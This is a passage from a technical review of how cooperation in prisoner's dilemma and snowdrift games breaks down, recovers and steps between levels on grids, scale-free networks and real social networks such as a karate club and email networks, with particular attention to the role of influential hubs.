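The high score lasts one round, because the influential node earns nothing once its neighbours have copied it.

On the grid, any compact group of surviving cooperators can start a recovery, whereas the two-hub model needed a hub to return to cooperation and earn a large total. Segovia-Martin works through the smallest compact group, a 3 × 3 block surrounded by defectors. The cooperators in the middle of each side each earn a total of 5, and the best-placed defector outside earns 3b, so the block grows when b is below 5/3. At b = 1.3 the totals are 5 and 3.9, or 0.63 and 0.49 after averaging. Recovery works here with averaged payoffs because most players have eight neighbours, so dividing by the number of neighbours rarely changes who scores higher.

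To measure the recovery, Kim and colleagues averaged the cooperator density over about a thousand breakdowns. The average falls steeply and then climbs back gradually. Late in the climb, the gap between the density and its usual level shrinks as exp(−t/τ), where t is the number of rounds and the recovery time τ is about 4.4. About a fifth of the remaining gap closes each round, so half of it is gone after about three rounds and 90% after about ten.

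Recovery is quick but slower than collapse, because defection jumps across the grid through the one-way links, while cooperation mostly has to spread from the edges of clusters. Cooperation can also spread from the influential node through those links, but less effectively. A cooperator never scores more than 1, so it can't get every watcher to copy it at once.

### The wait between breakdowns

Kim and colleagues also measured the waiting time from one breakdown to the next and fit its distribution with two exponential parts. The time constants are 7.9 and 1,945 rounds without shortcuts, and 8.0 and 993 rounds with about 100 shortcuts.

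The longer waits follow an exponential distribution, which means that during them the chance of a breakdown is the same in every round, no matter how long it has been since the last one. Without shortcuts, this chance is about 1 in 1,945. Shortcuts roughly double it, and Kim and colleagues think this is because the influential node more often ends up defecting among cooperators.

The short waits mean that some breakdowns come in quick succession. Kim and colleagues attribute the two-part distribution to the interplay of the lattice and the payoffs but give no details. One possible cause is the three-round cycle of a lone defector, which scores 1.3 each time it returns to a single square. If the influential node is that defector, it could regain a high score as soon as the squares around it recover, even if the rest of the grid has not.

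The cause of the long waits is less clear, but two results suggest that changes among the influential node's neighbours matter more than its own mutations. Its own mutations are a plausible cause because half of all mutation draws leave the strategy unchanged, so a cooperating influential node mutates into a defector once every 2,000 rounds on average, which is close to 1,945. But if these mutations set the pace, the waits would grow without limit as the mutation rate approached zero. Kim and colleagues report that the distribution instead approaches a fixed form, which it has nearly reached at 0.001, although they give no waiting times for lower mutation rates. They also found no qualitative change when the influential node always defected and so could not mutate.

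Breakdowns have little effect on the long-run average level of cooperation. If one happens every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds and is almost over after 20, the grid spends no more than about 2% of its time recovering, plus a little extra when breakdowns cluster. A study that reported only the average could miss them.

### Shortcuts can slow the recovery

Kim and colleagues found that adding shortcuts sped up recovery at b = 1.45, where about 60% of players normally cooperate, but slowed it at b = 1.3, where about 76% do. The slowdown is unexpected because shortcuts should help any strategy to spread.

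The caption to the plot of recovery times reverses these two results. The caption is probably wrong, because the main text and the conclusions both say that shortcuts slow recovery when the usual level of cooperation is high, and that level is higher at b = 1.3.

Their explanation is that when cooperation is common, a new shortcut more often joins a defector to a cooperator, which gives the defector someone new to exploit. This is true of a defector's shortcuts but not of shortcuts overall. A defector's shortcut leads to a cooperator about 76% of the time at b = 1.3, where cooperation is more common, and 60% at b = 1.45. Among all random shortcuts, the share that join a cooperator to a defector is lower at b = 1.3 (36%) than at b = 1.45 (48%).

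For comparison, Masuda and Aihara (2024), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, use a 60 × 60 grid without an influential node, sum the payoffs, and rewire links without changing anyone's number of neighbours. More rewiring made the population settle faster at every temptation b they show. It reached nearly full cooperation sooner at b = 1.1 and full defection sooner at b = 3. At b = 1.7 it settled with fewer cooperators, because random links break up the clusters that protect them.

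Long-range links therefore carry strategies further but also weaken clusters, and these effects can work against each other. Recovery on Kim and colleagues' grid depends on clusters, so weaker clusters could account for the slower recovery at b = 1.3. This doesn't explain why the further spread of strategies outweighs the weakening of clusters at b = 1.45, where defectors are stronger. With only two values of the temptation b, we also can't tell whether the difference comes from the level of cooperation, as Kim and colleagues propose, or from the temptation itself.

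### When players revise one at a time

The trigger also suggests why breakdowns are rarer and milder when players don't all revise at once. Suppose players revise one at a time in random order, and scores update after each revision. The influential node has seven cooperating neighbours and scores 1.14. As soon as one of the seven revises, it copies the influential node, whose score falls to 0.98, and some cooperators can now outscore it. With 205 watchers and seven neighbours in random order, about 26 watchers revise on average before the first neighbour does. With synchronous updating, all 205 revise while the score is still 1.14.

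The usual complaint about synchronous updating is the opposite, that it makes cooperation look too robust. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, in which a single defector starts at the centre of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. When all players revised their strategies together, cooperators and defectors formed elaborate patterns. When they revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, report that later work either found Nowak and May's conclusions robust or found the effect only in particular versions of the game.

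The milder breakdowns are probably more realistic, but people often react to outdated information. If watchers acted on a score from a few rounds earlier, many could copy the influential node after its success had ended, and the breakdown could again be severe. Huberman and Glance tested delayed scores in a model without an influential player and found that longer delays led to more cooperation in the long run.

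### How far the result applies to ordinary hubs

Szabó and Fáth describe the unequal influence in this model as artificially built in, but one-way influence is common. *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions* (Su and Plotkin, 2021) cites a 2009 sample of Twitter users in which more than 99% of follower relationships were one-way, and a student friendship network in which more than half were.

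One-way links do not necessarily harm cooperation. Su and Plotkin study networks in which every player has the same number of links and the one-way links are spread evenly. When selection is weak and each player has many neighbours, cooperation is easiest to sustain if two thirds of the links are one-way. It can then survive at a benefit-to-cost ratio about 11% lower than in a network where every link is two-way. *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games* also refers to models in which artificially unequal influence markedly increases cooperation. These results concern which strategy does better in the long run, so they are compatible with occasional breakdowns of cooperation. Kim and colleagues' model is also much more extreme, because all its one-way links lead to a single player.

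As many players can copy the influential node as can copy a hub, but the node doesn't have a hub's extra earnings, so being widely copied is enough to cause the breakdowns in cooperation. In models where players are more likely to copy well-connected neighbours, hubs also have extra influence, but they play with everyone who can copy them.

The threshold of seven cooperating neighbours doesn't carry over to such hubs. If all the links to the influential node were two-way, it would have about 213 neighbours. With averaged payoffs and b = 1.3, it would outscore every cooperator if at least 164 of them, or 77%, cooperated. That is close to the usual level of cooperation, so the hub could often start a breakdown. But cooperation would then have to recover among all its neighbours before it could start another, whereas Kim and colleagues' influential node needs cooperation to recover only in a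 few squares around it. With summed payoffs, seven cooperating neighbours out of 213 would be enough for the hub to outscore any ordinary cooperator, so a defecting hub would keep its influence for much longer under the imitate-the-best rule.

Xia, Meloni and colleagues (2015) show in *Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns* that ordinary hubs can cause similar drops. They ran the weak prisoner's dilemma with summed payoffs and proportional imitation on scale-free networks of 10,000 players, with an average degree of 4. In each round, a player took part with a probability equal to its degree divided by the highest degree in the network. A player that sat out scored zero and could not be copied, but could still copy others.

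The cooperator density changed smoothly when everyone took part in every round, but when some players sat out, it occasionally dropped suddenly and recovered slowly. Xia and colleagues followed the five best-connected players and found that the drops came when one of these hubs switched to defection. A cooperating hub that normally outscores its neighbours scores zero when it sits out and may then copy a defector. The most connected player never sits out, so the risk is greater for hubs with fewer connections.

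The times between drops followed a power law, whereas on Kim and colleagues' grid they were exponentially distributed. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of activity. Cooperation was higher than usual between drops, so the long-run average was about the same as when everyone always took part. A follow-up, *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas* (2016), made activity depend on a player's payoff instead of its degree. When activity fell back to its baseline at an intermediate speed, the sudden drops disappeared and overall cooperation rose.

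## Copying the best-connected neighbour on a scale-free network

Kim and colleagues gave one player extra watchers, whereas a hub on a scale-free network already has many neighbours. Under the ordinary Fermi rule, however, each of those neighbours picks the hub no more often than it picks any other neighbour. In 2006, *Emergence of cooperation induced by preferential learning*, by Ren, Wang and colleagues, let players favour well-connected neighbours when choosing whom to copy. Cooperation then fell suddenly in one game and rose suddenly in another.

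The Barabási–Albert networks have 5,000 players and an average degree of 4. Players average their payoffs and use the Fermi rule, without mutation. The games are the weak prisoner's dilemma and a version of snowdrift. In this version, mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 − r and the defector earns 1 + r. In a well-mixed population playing this snowdrift game, the cooperator density would settle at 1 − r.

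### Choosing whom to copy

In each round, a player picks neighbour j, whose degree is kⱼ, with probability

kⱼ^α / (the sum of k^α over all the player's neighbours)

Ren and colleagues print the player's own degree in the numerator, but this must be a misprint, because the probabilities would not add up to 1. At α = 0 the player picks at random, as in the ordinary Fermi rule. Positive values favour hubs, and negative values favour neighbours with few links. For a player with two neighbours, one of degree 2 and one of degree 100, the probabilities are:

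| α | Picks the neighbour of degree 2 | Picks the neighbour of degree 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | about 1 in 312 million | almost certain |

These networks have only about two players with 100 neighbours. The largest degree is around 141, according to the formula in *Enhancement of cooperation by giving high-degree neighbors more help* (2018), which multiplies the smallest degree by the square root of the number of players.

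*Voter models on weighted networks* (Baronchelli, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) studies the same kind of choice without payoffs. A player picks a neighbour with a probability that depends on the neighbour's degree, then copies its opinion. If one player of degree k differs from everyone else, the chance that its opinion takes over the network is proportional to k^(1+α). A player with 100 neighbours is therefore as likely to take over as a player with 2 at α = −1, 50 times as likely at α = 0 and 2,500 times as likely at α = 1. The theory matches simulations well for small exponents, but the paper describes large exponents as an open problem, so the formula may fail at α = 5.

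Hubs use the rule too, which changes whom they copy. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, 99 with degree 4 and one that is another hub with degree 100. The first hub picks the other hub 1% of the time at α = 0, 20% of the time at α = 1 and practically always at α = 5.

### How much cooperation survives

Ren and colleagues started with the two strategies equally common, ran each simulation for 20,000 rounds and averaged the cooperator density over the last 10,000. They repeated this 20 times for each setting.

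In the prisoner's dilemma, favouring either hubs or players with few links led to more cooperation than choosing at random, over a wide range of values of the temptation b. Cooperation rose to a plateau as α became more negative. As α increased from zero, cooperation rose steeply to a peak and then fell, with the peak at a higher α when b was higher. Favouring hubs led to more cooperation than avoiding them when b was small, but less when b was large.

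Snowdrift had no such peak. Cooperation rose to a plateau in both directions, for almost every value of r.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2009) found a similar optimum in *Diversity-optimized cooperation on complex networks*, in which players also choose whom to copy according to a power of degree. They conclude that hubs help maintain cooperation but hinder its spread when they have too much influence. The two papers share authors, so this is not a fully independent check.

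Favouring hubs helps cooperation, even though Wu and colleagues found little cooperation on scale-free networks with averaged payoffs. One possible reason is that a hub's neighbours copy it sooner. Once most of them have done so, a cooperating hub has an average payoff close to 1 and a defecting hub has one close to 0. If the two hubs then compare payoffs, the defecting one is likely to switch.

But with a very high α, hubs compare themselves with each other immediately. In the two-hub model, the cooperating hub was safe in the first round partly because it had only a 1-in-51 chance of picking its rival. At α = 5, it would almost certainly pick the rival while the rival was still doing well. This could explain why too much hub influence lowers cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

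### Fluctuations when hubs are rarely copied

At α = −1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fluctuated often but stayed close to its average. To analyse the fluctuations, Ren and colleagues calculated a power spectrum, which treats a time series as a sum of waves and gives the strength of the wave at each frequency f. In many natural and economic series, the strength falls off as

S(f) ∝ 1/f^φ

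If φ is 0, the series is white noise, and its value in one round doesn't help predict the next. If φ is 2, the series behaves like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent step. In series with φ close to 1, known as 1/f noise or pink noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than in white noise but less dominant than in a random walk.

Ren and colleagues measured φ = 1.06 and conclude that cooperation has long-range correlations when hubs have little influence. They suggest that influential hubs would destroy these correlations by keeping their strategies fixed. They report a similar pattern in the snowdrift game at r = 0.5, although they give α as −1 in the text and −5 in the caption.

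The lack of hub influence may not explain the result, for several reasons. The prisoner's dilemma example uses b = 1.0, which removes the temptation to defect because a defector earns no more from a cooperator than another cooperator would. A player's payoff then depends only on how many of its neighbours cooperate.

Networks without hubs also produce power-law spectra. In *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, Fort and Viola had already found them on a lattice for some values of the temptation, although Ren and colleagues knew of no earlier 1/f pattern in evolutionary games. Fort and Viola's players keep their strategy if their total payoff is positive and change it if it is negative, instead of copying other players.

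Sakamoto and Ueda (2023), in *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph*, used averaged payoffs and the Fermi rule on a network of 1,024 players, each with four neighbours. They fitted exponents between 1.84 and 1.90 at four noise levels. A simple random walk, with no game, gave 1.88. When they changed the walk so that it tended to return to the middle, its spectrum flattened at low frequencies, much as the game's spectrum did when cooperators and defectors coexisted.

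These exponents are well above 1.06, so Sakamoto and Ueda have not reproduced Ren's result. But their second walk suggests how a slope near 1 could arise. If a series wanders but keeps returning to its average, its spectrum is flat at low frequencies and falls at close to 1/f² at high ones. A straight line fitted across the bend can have any slope in between. Ren's cooperator density also kept returning to its average. To connect the slope with hubs, we would need spectra over the same frequencies at several values of α, but Ren and colleagues show spectra only for negative α.

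### Drops in one game and surges in the other

When players strongly favour hubs, cooperation can change suddenly in both games. In snowdrift with r = 0.5 and α = 5, the cooperator density stayed near a steady level for long periods, dropped suddenly and then gradually recovered. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5 and α = 1, cooperation was usually low but sometimes surged, then quickly fell back. Ren and colleagues swap the two games in their abstract, but in their introduction, results and conclusions they attribute the drops to snowdrift and the surges to the prisoner's dilemma.

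They attribute the sudden changes in both games to a hub switching away from the prevailing strategy and many of its neighbours copying it. The hub switches to defection in the snowdrift game, where most players cooperate, and to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where most defect.

The payoffs in the two examples are almost identical. A defector earns 1.5 from a cooperator and two cooperators earn 1 each, but a cooperator facing a defector earns 0.5 in snowdrift and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. To see how much this matters, take a neighbour with four links, one to the hub and three to players who all follow the prevailing strategy. With the noise K set at 0.1, the Fermi rule gives these chances that the neighbour copies the hub once it has picked it:

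| The hub's switch | Hub's average payoff | Neighbour's average payoff | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift: to defection among cooperators | 1.5 | 0.875 | 99.8% |
| Snowdrift: back to cooperation among defectors | 0.5 | 0.375 | 78% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: to cooperation among defectors | 0 | 0.375 | 2% |

The first row shows the start of a drop. The hub's neighbours copy it at once, but even the best-connected player has only about 141 neighbours, less than 3% of the population, so a large drop needs a cascade. A cascade can happen at α = 5 because many of the hub's neighbours are the best-connected neighbour of another player. If one of them has 20 neighbours and only the hub among those defects, its average payoff is 1.43 after it starts to defect, so the players who copy it will probably defect a round later.

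Recovery starts when the hub has hardly any cooperators left to exploit. Ren and colleagues write that other hubs, which are still cooperating, then slowly bring cooperation back. This is possible in snowdrift even with averaged payoffs, because a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors still earns 0.5 per game (second row of the table). But if one of the defecting neighbour's other three contacts cooperates, the neighbour averages 0.75 per game, and its chance of copying the hub falls from 78% to 8%. Defectors next to the remaining cooperators are therefore slow to start cooperating again, while nothing similar slows the drop in cooperation.

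The surge is harder to explain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hub that starts cooperating among defectors earns nothing, and almost nobody copies it. Its average payoff equals the share of its neighbours who cooperate, so at least 38% of them must already be cooperating before it outscores the neighbour in the table. A hub's switch can therefore set off a surge only when unusually many of its neighbours already cooperate, which would make surges rare.

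Once a surge is under way, the hub's average payoff is close to 1, but any remaining defector whose neighbours all cooperate averages 1.5. If the hub picks such a defector, the hub copies it more than 99% of the time, and the surge is likely to end. Ren and colleagues say that high cooperation is unstable because the prisoner's dilemma favours defectors.

The difference in α could also matter. At α = 1, the hub with 99 ordinary neighbours picks one of them about 80% of the time, so it can often copy a successful defector with few links. At α = 5, it almost never picks one. The snowdrift hub could therefore cooperate for longer simply because it ignores most of its neighbours. Ren and colleagues changed both the game and α between their two examples, which therefore don't show how much of the contrast comes from each. Running each game at both values of α would separate the two effects.

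The usual level of cooperation limits how far it can drop, because only cooperators can switch to defection. In *From degree-correlated to payoff-correlated activity for an optimal resolution of social dilemmas*, where the best-connected players sometimes sit out, the drops are especially clear at a temptation of 2.1. At higher temptations they become harder to see because so few players usually cooperate.

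### Why hubs rarely switch

Ren and colleagues say that hubs usually keep their strategies because they earn a lot. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for another game: hubs play far more games than their neighbours, so they earn more and are unlikely to copy them. This explanation works when players compare total payoffs. But in Ren's model, players divide their payoffs by their degree, so a cooperating hub averages at most 1, the same maximum as a cooperator with two neighbours.

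In Szolnoki and colleagues' study, hubs practically never changed strategy when payoffs were summed, but they lost this stability when payoffs were averaged. High earnings therefore can't explain why hubs stay steady in Ren's model.

Two other explanations are possible, and neither requires a hub to earn more than its neighbours. If most of a hub's neighbours have copied it, the hub usually gets its own strategy back when it copies one of them. At α = 5, a hub also almost never considers neighbours with few links, however well they score. Both effects become stronger as α rises, so they could explain why jumps are rare even though payoffs are averaged.

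On this account, defection should usually reach a hub through another well-connected player. One could check this by recording what the hub and its best-connected neighbours did just before each drop. Ren and colleagues show only the cooperator density in example runs. They don't plot the hubs' strategies beside it, count how many drops follow a hub's switch, or report how often hubs switch without causing a drop.

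### Tests of the hubs' role

Du, Cao and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary games on scale-free networks with a preferential selection mechanism*, used the same degree-weighted choice in both games. When α was positive, the cooperator density depended strongly on the hubs' starting strategies, which they confirmed by fixing the strategies of some hubs. This is good evidence that hubs help to set the level of cooperation under this rule, but it doesn't show that a hub switching in the middle of a run causes a sudden jump.

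The clearest evidence that hubs cause sudden changes in cooperation comes from models with summed payoffs. Xia and colleagues matched drops in cooperation to hubs, and Szolnoki and colleagues traced a surge to one hub. That surge also lasted, whereas Ren's surges faded.

A more direct test is to switch the hubs' strategies deliberately. In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci simulated Barabási–Albert networks of 10,000 players for 10,000 rounds, changed the strategies of one to five hubs, and gave the population another 6,000 rounds to recover. They did 100 runs for each setting.

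With summed payoffs and proportional imitation, turning cooperating hubs into defectors could set off avalanches of defection. About a sixth of the prisoner's dilemma runs and a third of the snowdrift runs never returned to their earlier level of cooperation. Under the imitate-the-best rule, about a tenth of the runs in each game failed to recover. Small random changes elsewhere in the network had no effect.

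With averaged payoffs, switching the hubs had no noticeable effect. This is a serious problem for Ren's explanation because some of the games were identical. At r = 0.5, Tomassini and colleagues' snowdrift payoffs are the same as those in Ren's example of sudden drops, although Ren defines r differently. Their study also included the prisoner's dilemma at b = 1.5.

Under proportional imitation, the results most likely differ because the models have different ways of choosing whom a player copies. A neighbour with four links picks the hub only a quarter of the time, and many neighbours will not pick it until its average payoff has fallen. In Ren's model at α = 5, nearly all of the hub's neighbours look at it in the first round. Every neighbour also looks at the hub immediately under the imitate-the-best rule, so the lack of any effect there must have another cause. One possible cause is that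 cooperation was much lower with averaged payoffs in Tomassini's simulations, so it had less room to fall.

Timing could also contribute. With summed payoffs and the imitate-the-best rule, Tomassini and colleagues found more cooperation and much smaller fluctuations when players revised their strategies one at a time. Timing made little difference under proportional imitation, and they suggest that the randomness in that rule softens cascades much as revising one at a time does. Ren's players also copy at random, but at α = 5 their choice of whom to copy is almost fixed, so drops in cooperation could still depend on everyone revising together.

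The missing test is to switch a hub in Ren's model at several values of α, with payoffs still averaged, and compare the result with switching an ordinary player. On Kim and colleagues' grid, cooperation can drop suddenly even with averaged payoffs when enough players copy the same node. If degree-weighted choice has the same effect on a scale-free network, switching a hub should do little at α = 0 and much more as α rises.

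## Cooperation on email, online-community and karate-club networks

Flipping one player's strategy and comparing the outcome with flips elsewhere is the test missing from Ren's model. Holme and colleagues had already done it in 2003, in a model with summed payoffs and the imitate-the-best rule. Their players also mutate, and all of them update at once. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma on four networks of real contacts:

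| Network | Players | Links | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| pussokram.com, an online community | 29,341 | 115,684 | 7.9 |
| nioki.com, an online community | 50,259 | 239,452 | 9.5 |
| Email exchanges | 40,346 | 58,224 | 2.9 |
| University karate club | 34 | 78 | 4.6 |

The karate club is a standard small test case. Wayne Zachary studied it from 1970 to 1972 and recorded which members interacted with each other outside the club.

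### A few levels, and what separates them

On these networks, the cooperator density spikes both up and down, and also steps between a few quasi-stable levels. These levels appear as peaks in a histogram of the density. The peaks keep their positions and relative heights when the mutation rate changes, so Holme and colleagues call them a kind of fingerprint of the network. Many short runs with different random numbers give the same peaks as one long run.

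The constant heights suggest that a step between levels usually takes only one mutation. If so, halving the mutation rate doubles the time spent at every level, so each level keeps its share of the total time. A step that needed two mutations in the same round would happen a quarter as often, so the shares would change.

At the high levels cooperators earn comparatively well, and at the low levels defectors do. The defectors' earnings also show how mixed the two groups are, because they come only from links to cooperators:

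number of mixed links = (number of defectors × their average payoff) / b

On pussokram.com, with b = 1.35, about 40% of all links at the low level connect a cooperator to a defector. This share is high, since randomly assigned strategies would give at most 50% on average. Yet about 95% of the cooperators belong to a single connected cluster. Holme and colleagues infer that many defectors exploit the well-connected cooperators who hold the cluster together.

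### The karate club, round by round

The club is small enough to follow by hand. At b = 1.4, Holme and colleagues look at a stretch in which it alternates between two configurations. Three members matter most. A always cooperates, B always defects, and C switches every round. C is linked to both of the others, but A and B are not linked to each other. Applying the rules to the club's published links gives these scores:

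| Member | Links | First configuration | Second configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | cooperates, scores 6 | cooperates, scores 10 |
| B | 17 | defects, scores 5.6 | defects, scores 12.6 |
| C | 12 | defects, scores 4.2 | cooperates, scores 4 |

In the first configuration A narrowly outscores B, so C copies A. Four other members also start cooperating. All five are linked to B, who now has nine cooperators to exploit instead of four, and B's score rises to 12.6. A gains only four cooperating neighbours and reaches 10. Because B is now ahead, the same five members copy B's defection, and the club returns to the first configuration.

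The cycle depends on A and B having no link. If they were linked, B would earn another 1.4 from A in the first configuration and score 7. C would then see B scoring higher than A and keep defecting.

Now suppose a mutation makes B, the best-connected member of the club, cooperate in the first configuration. B's score falls from 5.6 to 4. C, still defecting, has one more cooperator to exploit, and its score rises from 4.2 to 5.6. In the next round B copies C and defects again, while C copies A, who still has 6, and cooperates. Both would have made the same moves without the mutation. By Holme and colleagues' count, the mutation changes the next move of only one member, who has two links.

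If the same flip happens one round later, B scores 9 as a cooperator in the second configuration. Every remaining defector is linked to B and scores at most 5.6, so they all copy B and the whole club cooperates in the next round.

B can just as easily end full cooperation. If another mutation later makes B defect, all 17 of B's contacts copy B at once, and the club returns to the alternation within about five rounds.

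Some mutations cause smaller changes. In the first configuration, flipping the strategy of a certain fourth member stops the alternation and leaves the club in a fixed pattern until the next mutation. Holme and colleagues therefore think that a quasi-stable level is usually a family of similar states that differ in the strategies of only a few players.

The club spends most of its time at another level, full defection. A lone cooperator there earns nothing while each of its neighbours earns 1.4 from it, so it immediately returns to defecting. The club leaves full defection only when several linked members mutate in the same round, which is rare among 34 people.

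### Flipping one player at a time

Holme and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on the large networks. They pause a run at some moment and switch mutation off. Because the imitate-the-best rule is deterministic, the population soon settles into a fixed pattern or a cycle. They let one cycle finish, flip a single player's strategy, and run the model, still without mutation, until it settles into a cycle again. Then they compare the cooperator density with its value before the flip.

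A population that alternates will look different from one round to the next even if the flip had no effect. Holme and colleagues therefore search the new cycle for the configuration in which the fewest players have a different strategy from the original. If the population has returned to its old cycle, the measured effect is zero.

They applied the test at four moments, each at a different quasi-stable level, and looked at the ten flips with the largest effects at each. Some single flips moved the population to another level, but only a few players could cause this at any given moment, and the population could reach only some of the other levels. Without any flip, the density moved by no more than 0.008, so the population did not change levels on its own.

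All the players behind these largest effects were hubs. The least connected of them had 111 links, more than ten times the average in any of the networks. But being a hub did not guarantee one of the largest effects, and on average only 5.5 of the ten best-connected players were among the ten whose flips mattered most. This is because a player's importance also depends on the round, as in the karate club, where B's importance changes completely from one round to the next.

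This also explains why the levels last. At a mutation rate of 0.001, each player mutates about once in 1,000 rounds. If only three players could end the current level, and could do so in any round, that level would last about 330 rounds on average, even though about 30 to 50 players mutate every round in networks of this size.

The test covers only four moments in the run, so it can't show every possible step. No flip at these moments appeared to lead to the level at which about 35% of players cooperate, but the run reached that level around round 8,250, through a single mutation from another configuration at the 65% level. The test is therefore good evidence that one hub can cause a step, but much weaker evidence about which hubs matter over a whole run.

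### Too many links among the top hubs

Holme and colleagues argue that for steps to occur, degrees must be very unequal, so that one player can affect many others directly or indirectly. The best-connected players must also not all be linked to each other. If they were, they would all adopt the same strategy and most of the network would follow them, so the only changes would be small fluctuations or steps that involve nearly everyone.

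A link between the hubs helped in the two-hub model because it let a defecting hub copy a cooperating hub with a higher payoff, but it is a problem in these networks because the imitate-the-best rule makes linked hubs adopt the same strategy too quickly. Two hubs without a link can keep opposite strategies for a long time, each with its own followers, and the density then depends on which hubs cooperate.

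Holme and colleagues tested whether hubs in real networks have fewer links to each other than expected by chance. They counted the links among the ten best-connected players in each network, out of a possible 45, and compared the counts with those in random rewirings that keep every player's degree. Pussokram.com had 8 such links, against about 30 expected. The email network had 9 against about 25, and nioki.com had 6 against about 10.

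When they ran the game on a rewired network, they still saw spikes but no quasi-stable levels. This fits their argument, but rewiring also destroys triangles and communities, so the test does not isolate the effect of the links between hubs.

Changing only the links between hubs isolates their effect better. In their Barabási–Albert networks of 20,000 players, with b = 1.4, Holme and colleagues either removed all links within a group of top hubs or added all the missing ones.

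| Change among the top hubs | What happened to the cooperator density |
|---|---|
| Links removed within a small group | Steps and spikes, most like those on the real networks |
| Links removed within a larger group | More levels and more frequent steps, until they blurred together |
| All missing links added | No steps, a high usual level, and larger and wider spikes |

The blurring would be expected if each unlinked hub can take either strategy independently of the others. Three such hubs allow eight combinations and ten allow 1,024, so many that the levels lie too close together to tell apart.

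When the hubs are all linked to one another, a single mutation can spread through all of them. At b = 1.4, a hub that defects while all its neighbours cooperate outscores every cooperating hub with less than 1.4 times as many links. Those hubs copy it, then their own neighbours copy them, and few well-connected cooperators remain to restore cooperation. Holme and colleagues give much the same explanation. They write that the mutation briefly increases the number of cooperators, but they must mean defectors, because they add in the same sentence that cooperation takes longer to return.

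Adding links between hubs also raises their degrees, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of connecting them to each other. It also relies on judging example runs by eye, without counting steps or spikes. Even so, changing the links among a small group of players removed the steps from the whole network's behaviour, which is hard to explain unless the links between hubs matter.

### Other real networks

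Few later studies have looked for jumps on real networks. Most examine which strategy wins in the long run. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), for instance, also uses the karate club network, along with four other small networks, including ones of dolphins and grooming primates, but calculates how large the benefit of cooperation must be relative to its cost. Wang (2026) studies a similar question in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, using collaboration networks from the software site GitHub. Wang's model has no mutation after the first mutant appears, so the population must end in full cooperation or full defection and can't keep jumping between levels of cooperation.

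Spikes do appear in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (Cameron and Cintrón-Arias, 2012), which simulates the game on Facebook friendships at the California Institute of Technology from September 2005. The largest connected group had 762 members, with about 44 friends each. Each player's payoffs are summed. At each step, one randomly chosen player gives up its strategy and adopts cooperation or defection, with probability proportional to the total fitness of the neighbours using that strategy.

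In a handful of the ten runs that Cameron and Cintrón-Arias plot, the cooperator density falls sharply and then returns to a sustained level. Their model has neither mutation nor synchronous updating, so downward spikes can occur without either. They note that these drops resemble those found by Kim and colleagues and by Eguíluz and colleagues. But they don't trace any drop to a hub, and their copying rule depends much more on chance.

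Cooperator density after a million updates also varied widely across 100 runs, from 22% to 100%, with a median of 84%. The middle half of the runs spanned about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 on small-world and random networks of similar size. The Facebook network may have several lasting levels of cooperation, but the wider spread could also come from the game, since the benefit of cooperating was 150 times its cost on the Facebook network and 6 times on the others. Because there was no mutation, runs that had not reached full cooperation or full defection could also still have been on their way there.

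*Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008) stays much closer to Holme's rules. It uses the weak prisoner's dilemma, summed payoffs and the imitate-the-best rule, but no mutation. One of its networks links 1,133 email addresses at a Spanish university. The other links 10,680 users of the encryption program PGP who had vouched for each other's keys.

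On the email network, average cooperation fell from nearly 100% to about 15% as b rose from 1 towards 2. On the PGP network, it changed by at most 10% over almost the whole range. Lozano and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the communities. PGP communities are loosely connected to each other, and many contain a local hub, a member with far more links inside the community than anyone else. Most members copy that hub directly, and its influence makes it hard for a strategy picked up from outside to spread. The email communities have no such hubs and are densely connected to each other.

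A local hub can therefore fix the strategy of its own community without controlling the whole network. If mutations occasionally changed the strategies of such hubs, cooperation on the PGP network might change in many small steps, one community at a time, instead of jumping between a few widely separated levels. Lozano and colleagues could not have seen this because their model had no mutation and they averaged over 1,000 runs.

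Their email and PGP networks also give reason to doubt that Holme's second condition, sparse links among hubs, is common. In both networks, well-connected players tend to link to each other, and this tendency is three times as strong in the PGP network. The measure covers all links, so the ten biggest hubs could still have few links to each other. But Holme and colleagues themselves left open whether sparse links among hubs are typical of social networks outside online communities.

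Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, simulated a co-author network of 942 researchers in genetic programming, a branch of computer science. Players summed their payoffs and used a form of proportional imitation, again without mutation. Once the population had settled, switching one player's strategy did not disturb the distribution of strategies.

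Luthi and colleagues therefore made a more drastic change, switching the strategy of a well-connected player who followed the majority, along with those of all its neighbours who had the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, where cooperation was high, cooperation sometimes fell a lot but then returned to its earlier level, at speeds that varied between runs. At T = 1.7 and 1.9, the level of cooperation oscillated more but also tended to recover.

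They conclude that the usual levels are very robust. However, their plots also show that some populations that had settled at a much lower level than the others rose to the common level after the flip. This is closer to a step, because the disturbance moved these populations from one lasting level of cooperation to a higher one.

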